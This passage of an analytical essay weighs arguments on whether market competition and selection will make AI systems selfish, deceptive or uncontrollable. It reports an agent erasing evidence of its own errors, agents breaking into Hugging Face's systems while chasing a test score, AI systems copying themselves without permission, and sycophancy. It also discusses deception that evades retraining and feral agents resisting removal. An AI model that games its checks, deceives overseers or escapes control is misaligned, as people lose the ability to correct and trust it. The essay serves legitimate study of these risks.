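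His evidence for this premise is historical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated, including some dangerous ones. Opacity was a correlated trait: nobody wanted it, but it came with better performance. This history is fairly good evidence that developers will give up a safety property to get a more capable system, but weak evidence that the systems become selfish, because being hard to explain did not help AlphaZero spread at anyone's expense.

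The broad definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a mechanical loom would be selfish too. Selection for cheap and capable systems will almost certainly favour selfishness in this sense, but that doesn't mean the selected systems will deceive their owners or resist being switched off. To show that they will, one would need a separate argument that deception and resistance lead to more copies of a system.

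Hendrycks doesn't claim the outcome is inevitable. He suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, restricting what agents can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects.

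| | Typical natural selection | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Copying errors and recombination | Unclear, but possibly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Direction of changes | None | Engineers partly foresee the effects |

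The more that intelligent designers direct the process, Boudry and Friederich argue, the less we can infer from what natural selection did to animals.

However, some of these differences do not make the process safer. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, yet they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Intelligent direction can also speed evolution up. Luc Steels, who co-wrote with the biologists in the dispute described below, finds the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, partly because AI systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model produced the agent that removed the evidence of its own errors in only two modifications. Foresight helps a lineage meet whatever criterion decides which variants survive, so safety depends more on that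 criterion than on foresight.

Boudry and Friederich's main argument is that the traits competition favours depend on the criterion for selection. People have bred animals for thousands of years, and the competition to reproduce has often favoured docility. A version of the argument published on the website Human Progress gives the example of dogs. Owners usually put down a dog that attacks a person, or at least stop it from breeding. People have bred some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression towards other animals, which shows that the result depends on what breeders want. Boudry and Friederich think AI developers are in the breeder's position. Developers choose which systems to keep and want obedient ones, so even fierce market competition need not produce ruthless systems.

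Muir's hens, which became gentle under selection for output, support part of this. But the quail he selected for their own weight became more dangerous to one another, even though he fully controlled their breeding. Controlling breeding is therefore not enough if the breeder measures the wrong thing.

Boudry and Friederich concede that selection could make highly intelligent AI systems a grave danger to human societies if the systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether market competition is already selection of this kind.

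### Who controls the copying?

In an April 2026 article on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller and colleagues argued that comparing AI with domestic animals is too reassuring. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objections at length and answers them. Quillette published a version of this essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues replied in PNAS, and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds to that reply.

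Müller and colleagues object that domestication assumes central control over copying. Anyone can easily copy and modify a model with published weights, or a template for building agents. Domestication comes in degrees, though. Human Progress points out that house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers decides how many copies exist and when to retire them. Heylighen (2026) notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from the prompts it receives. Copies of the same version therefore have the same weights, and selection between them can act only on differences in their prompts, memories or tools. New weights appear when a developer trains another version, usually weeks or months later. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within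 minutes, which would require AI systems that modify and copy themselves without a developer.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer retire the model, but humans still control its spread because people make the copies. Agents that copy themselves would weaken that control too. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted, and a 2026 study in which they copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The biologists add that this ability did not evolve, but that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

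Evolution requires more than the ability to self-copy. The copies must also keep finding computers to run on, and some must change in ways that they pass on. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because exact copies introduce no new variation. An agent can also escape control over its actions without escaping control over its reproduction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped control over their actions, but nothing in METR's account suggests that the attack gave them descendants.

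If self-copying agents began to evolve, attempts to remove them would add another source of selection. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running on other people's computers, and one in a thousand has an inherited trait that makes it harder to detect. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait.

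| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two clean-ups | 100 | 250 | 71% |

The clean-ups have removed more than 99.9 per cent of the agents, but most of those left are resistant. If the resistant agents more than double between clean-ups, their numbers grow despite the losses.

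Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither comparison is very reassuring. If most computer viruses don't evolve, decades of containing them are weak evidence about agents that do. Parasites in Stringmol destroyed their hosts when the population was well mixed. When a shortage of hosts does restrain a parasite, this protects whatever the parasite depends on. A feral AI would depend directly on computers and electricity, and on people only as long as it needed them to maintain both.

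A reader's comment on Boudry's essay makes a better case for optimism. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they remain much friendlier than wolves. Feral AI would likewise start with the dispositions that developers trained into it. How long these would last is uncertain. Boudry writes that a drive for dominance would need either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But simpler traits can change much faster. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed within 25 rounds, partly because the language model rewriting the prompts was already able to be brief.

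### Do many breeders make an ecosystem?

People can control how AI systems are copied without any of them controlling the overall result. Müller and colleagues describe selection at several stages, which they think looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might choose a docile model, but a platform that uses it might favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and criminals might favour versions that are good at attacking computers.

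Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds by following their own preferences, often unaware of the long-term effects. In his view, having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. Someone who breeds a harmful AI system is still a breeder pursuing their own aims, much as a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive for its own profit.

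He is right that this is different from blind selection, but the distinction does not settle how dangerous it is. Suppose a harmful trait, such as a habit of misleading customers, gives a system 10 per cent more copies than an otherwise identical system. Developers who check for the trait detect it 15 per cent of the time in each generation and discard the system. If s is the advantage, d is the chance of detection and q is the share of copying done by people who don't check, the trait spreads when

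(1 + s)(1 − (1 − q)d) > 1

If everybody checks, q is zero and the left-hand side is 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, so the trait declines. If half of all copying happens without checks, the left-hand side is 1.1 × 0.925, or about 1.02, and the trait slowly spreads. So a trait that careful developers would eliminate can survive if enough others ignore it.

This calculation assumes that all developers draw on the same pool of systems. If careful and careless developers kept their systems separate, the trait would disappear from one group and spread in the other, which is closer to Boudry's comparison with dog breeds. But Boudry and Friederich describe competitors borrowing from each other, which makes a shared pool more plausible. Separation also would not help the people harmed by the careless group's systems.

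Human selection can also produce harmful results when nobody intends harm. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users chose all the assistants, as in Boudry's decentralised breeding, and no user was trying to harm the group. Selfish assistants still spread when the groups were large. Real users might do better, but the result shows why human selection alone is not enough reason to expect outcomes that humans want.

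### Can buyers see what they are selecting?

Hendrycks distinguishes between AI systems that are useful and systems that only appear useful, since people may adopt both. His examples of competition between products suggest that markets are better at improving the qualities customers notice than at removing harms they don't notice. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because they could see its errors and broken pages, and competition brought them browsers with more useful features. Social media users can tell that short videos are entertaining, but they may not notice the effect on their well-being, and competitors copied TikTok's addictive format.

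Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, selecting dogs for their appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

The reply is fair about the history, but missing a failure has different consequences for an AI model. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.0003. The model could therefore pass every test and still fail roughly three times per 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. A breeder who overlooks a dog's rare bad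 temper puts far fewer people at risk, because a single dog does not work in thousands of homes at once.

This calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to play dead in tests, even though he controlled which of them could reproduce.

Boudry argues that developers do select successfully, partly because AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive and select against deception in later releases. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools and that models have been scoring better on alignment tests. If Rinehart is right, this counts against Hendrycks's claim that competition steadily erodes safety. It suggests that customers and regulators can make safe behaviour commercially valuable, at least when they can observe it.

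Better test scores are weaker evidence about behaviour that the tests do not detect. In Eicher's simulations, scores rose during the spread of harmful beliefs that looked good, and anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken this for successful domestication. The simulations do not show that real alignment scores are misleading in the same way. To find out, developers would need to compare those scores with failures that emerge later in ordinary use.

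Retraining might remove a model's tendency to deceive, or only the deception that the company noticed. In terms of Price's equation, retraining is a change in transmission, because the company alters the model before passing it on. This change can counteract selection for deception if it works as intended, but it can strengthen that selection if it makes deception harder to detect.

### Does greater ability bring a desire for control?

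Müller and colleagues raise another difference between AI and farm animals. Breeders usually selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which hardly affected how well the breeders could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets people control other animals.

Boudry's counterexample is chess. Programmers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs now play far better than any person but have become no harder to control. This refutes the idea that any increase in ability brings a desire for dominance. It is weaker evidence about systems that can write software, use the internet and persuade people, because a chess program can only choose moves.

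Müller and colleagues' argument also works if ability doesn't create such a desire but only makes a system harder to control whenever something else, such as a badly chosen goal, puts it in conflict with its operators. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were pursuing a test score, and their skill at breaking into computers made that goal much more dangerous.

According to a separate argument, called instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside because it doesn't depend on evolution, and Boudry has since called it weak and speculative. Heylighen also rejects it, arguing that real-world goals involve too many interacting conditions for any system to compute the complete goal function that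 the argument assumes. This objection is probably too strong, because a system doesn't need the complete function to predict that being switched off would interrupt its task.

Boudry also questions whether current AI systems could have interests. Citing the researcher Eric Drexler, he notes that a single "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks and disappear. Selection acts on parameters, architectures and training methods, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. He concludes that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

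This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's argument about retraining. If companies select against models that they catch deceiving people, whether a model's traits persist does depend on whether its deception succeeds, because companies don't catch successful deception. The model doesn't need to be aware of this, just as the moth in Boudry's own example doesn't know that its wing pattern deceives predators.

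His point about short-lived systems is more persuasive. If nothing persists between tasks, there is no agent whose survival could matter to it, and a habit of self-preservation would have little chance to be useful. This protection weakens when agents keep memories, tools and changes to their own code, as the self-evolving agents described earlier do. Developers can choose how much they let agents keep.

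### Selfish, sycophantic or just badly selected?

Heylighen expects selection on AI systems to produce something quite different from dominance. Living things have to keep repairing and feeding themselves, and natural selection eliminated those that failed. The survivors have internal mechanisms that substitute for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of its taste, before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that our values, including the desire for power, developed from such mechanisms in creatures that competed for resources.

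AI systems have no such history. If a data centre loses power, its staff restore the power and the model does nothing. AI systems are selected to meet users' demands, and reinforcement learning from human feedback automates this selection by making responses that people approve of more likely. Heylighen therefore expects AI to become submissive and sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. He considers this dangerous too, and cites reports of people who developed paranoia or psychosis, or took their own lives, after chatbots encouraged their beliefs.

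Selection for approval explains sycophancy more easily than selection for dominance does. But Heylighen and Hendrycks both predict sycophancy, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that people reward AI systems for saying what people believe to be true, which could produce systems that behave like a "yes man". Boudry mentions sycophancy as a sign of how thoroughly companies have domesticated AI.

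Heylighen sees a sycophantic system as serving its user, even if badly, whereas Hendrycks sees pleasing users as one of several ways for a system to spread, and expects users who depend on a system to be reluctant to switch it off. By Hendrycks's definition, a chatbot could be submissive in every conversation and have no desire for power, yet still be selfish if its flattery gained it more users at their expense.

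Selection for approval can favour harms other than flattery. When El and Zou trained models on the preferences of a simulated audience, false or unsupported claims increased in five of the six combinations of task and model. It is therefore too generous to say that this selection rewards "usefulness". Heylighen acknowledges the general problem that people and AI systems exploit imperfect measures of success.

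The philosophers Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is the source of the danger in evolutionary AI. Pilgrim and colleagues cite their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The simulated market that charged for tokens also suggests that harm doesn't require selfishness. If a customer had used its mostly wrong answers to calculate doses of medicine, the harm would have been serious even though no agent was selfish in the ordinary sense.

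This weakens both sides of the original dispute. Hendrycks does not need to show that AI systems will become selfish to show that competition can make them dangerous, because a poorly chosen criterion and a sufficiently powerful system are enough. Boudry and Friederich cannot establish that AI will be safe by showing that breeders will make it docile, since a docile system can still fail in ways its breeders never tested or obey someone who wants to cause harm.

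### What evidence would decide the question?

Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard for regulators to use without measurable thresholds. The distinction is also hard to test because the two sides can describe the same event differently. If a criminal modifies a published model and the new version spreads, Boudry can call this breeding by a bad actor, while Müller and colleagues can call it part of an ecosystem.

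The most informative evidence about market competition would be a record of which model versions companies kept, built on and retired, together with an independent audit of each version's behaviour. The auditors would have to withhold their results from developers and customers until the record was complete, so that the audit did not affect which models survived. Researchers could then compare models of similar ability and price. The results would support Hendrycks if the versions that misled people more often in the audit gained more users and had more later versions built on them, and Boudry and Friederich if those versions did worse on both measures.

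The researchers must match models by ability, because more capable models might both sell better and mislead people more often. Deception could then spread alongside ability without itself increasing sales. The researchers would also have to measure each model before and after retraining, to separate selection between models from changes that companies made to them. A neutral control is impossible, because no company will choose its next model at random. The closest substitute would be to publish the audit results in some markets and not in others. If harmful traits spread only where buyers could not see the results, poor information would be the main problem, and disclosure would be a promising remedy.

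The decisive evidence for feral AI would be a line of agents that kept copying itself after its owners tried to stop it, and whose later members inherited changes that made them harder to remove. A single escaped agent would not be enough, however much damage it did. No one in the dispute reports such a line. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be dangerous, and they disagree mostly about how close it is.

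Waiting for that observation would be a poor policy, because containment would already have failed by then. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the case for that ban does not depend on who is right about the market. But central control of all copying would also restrict published weights, where the disagreement about many breeders matters much more.
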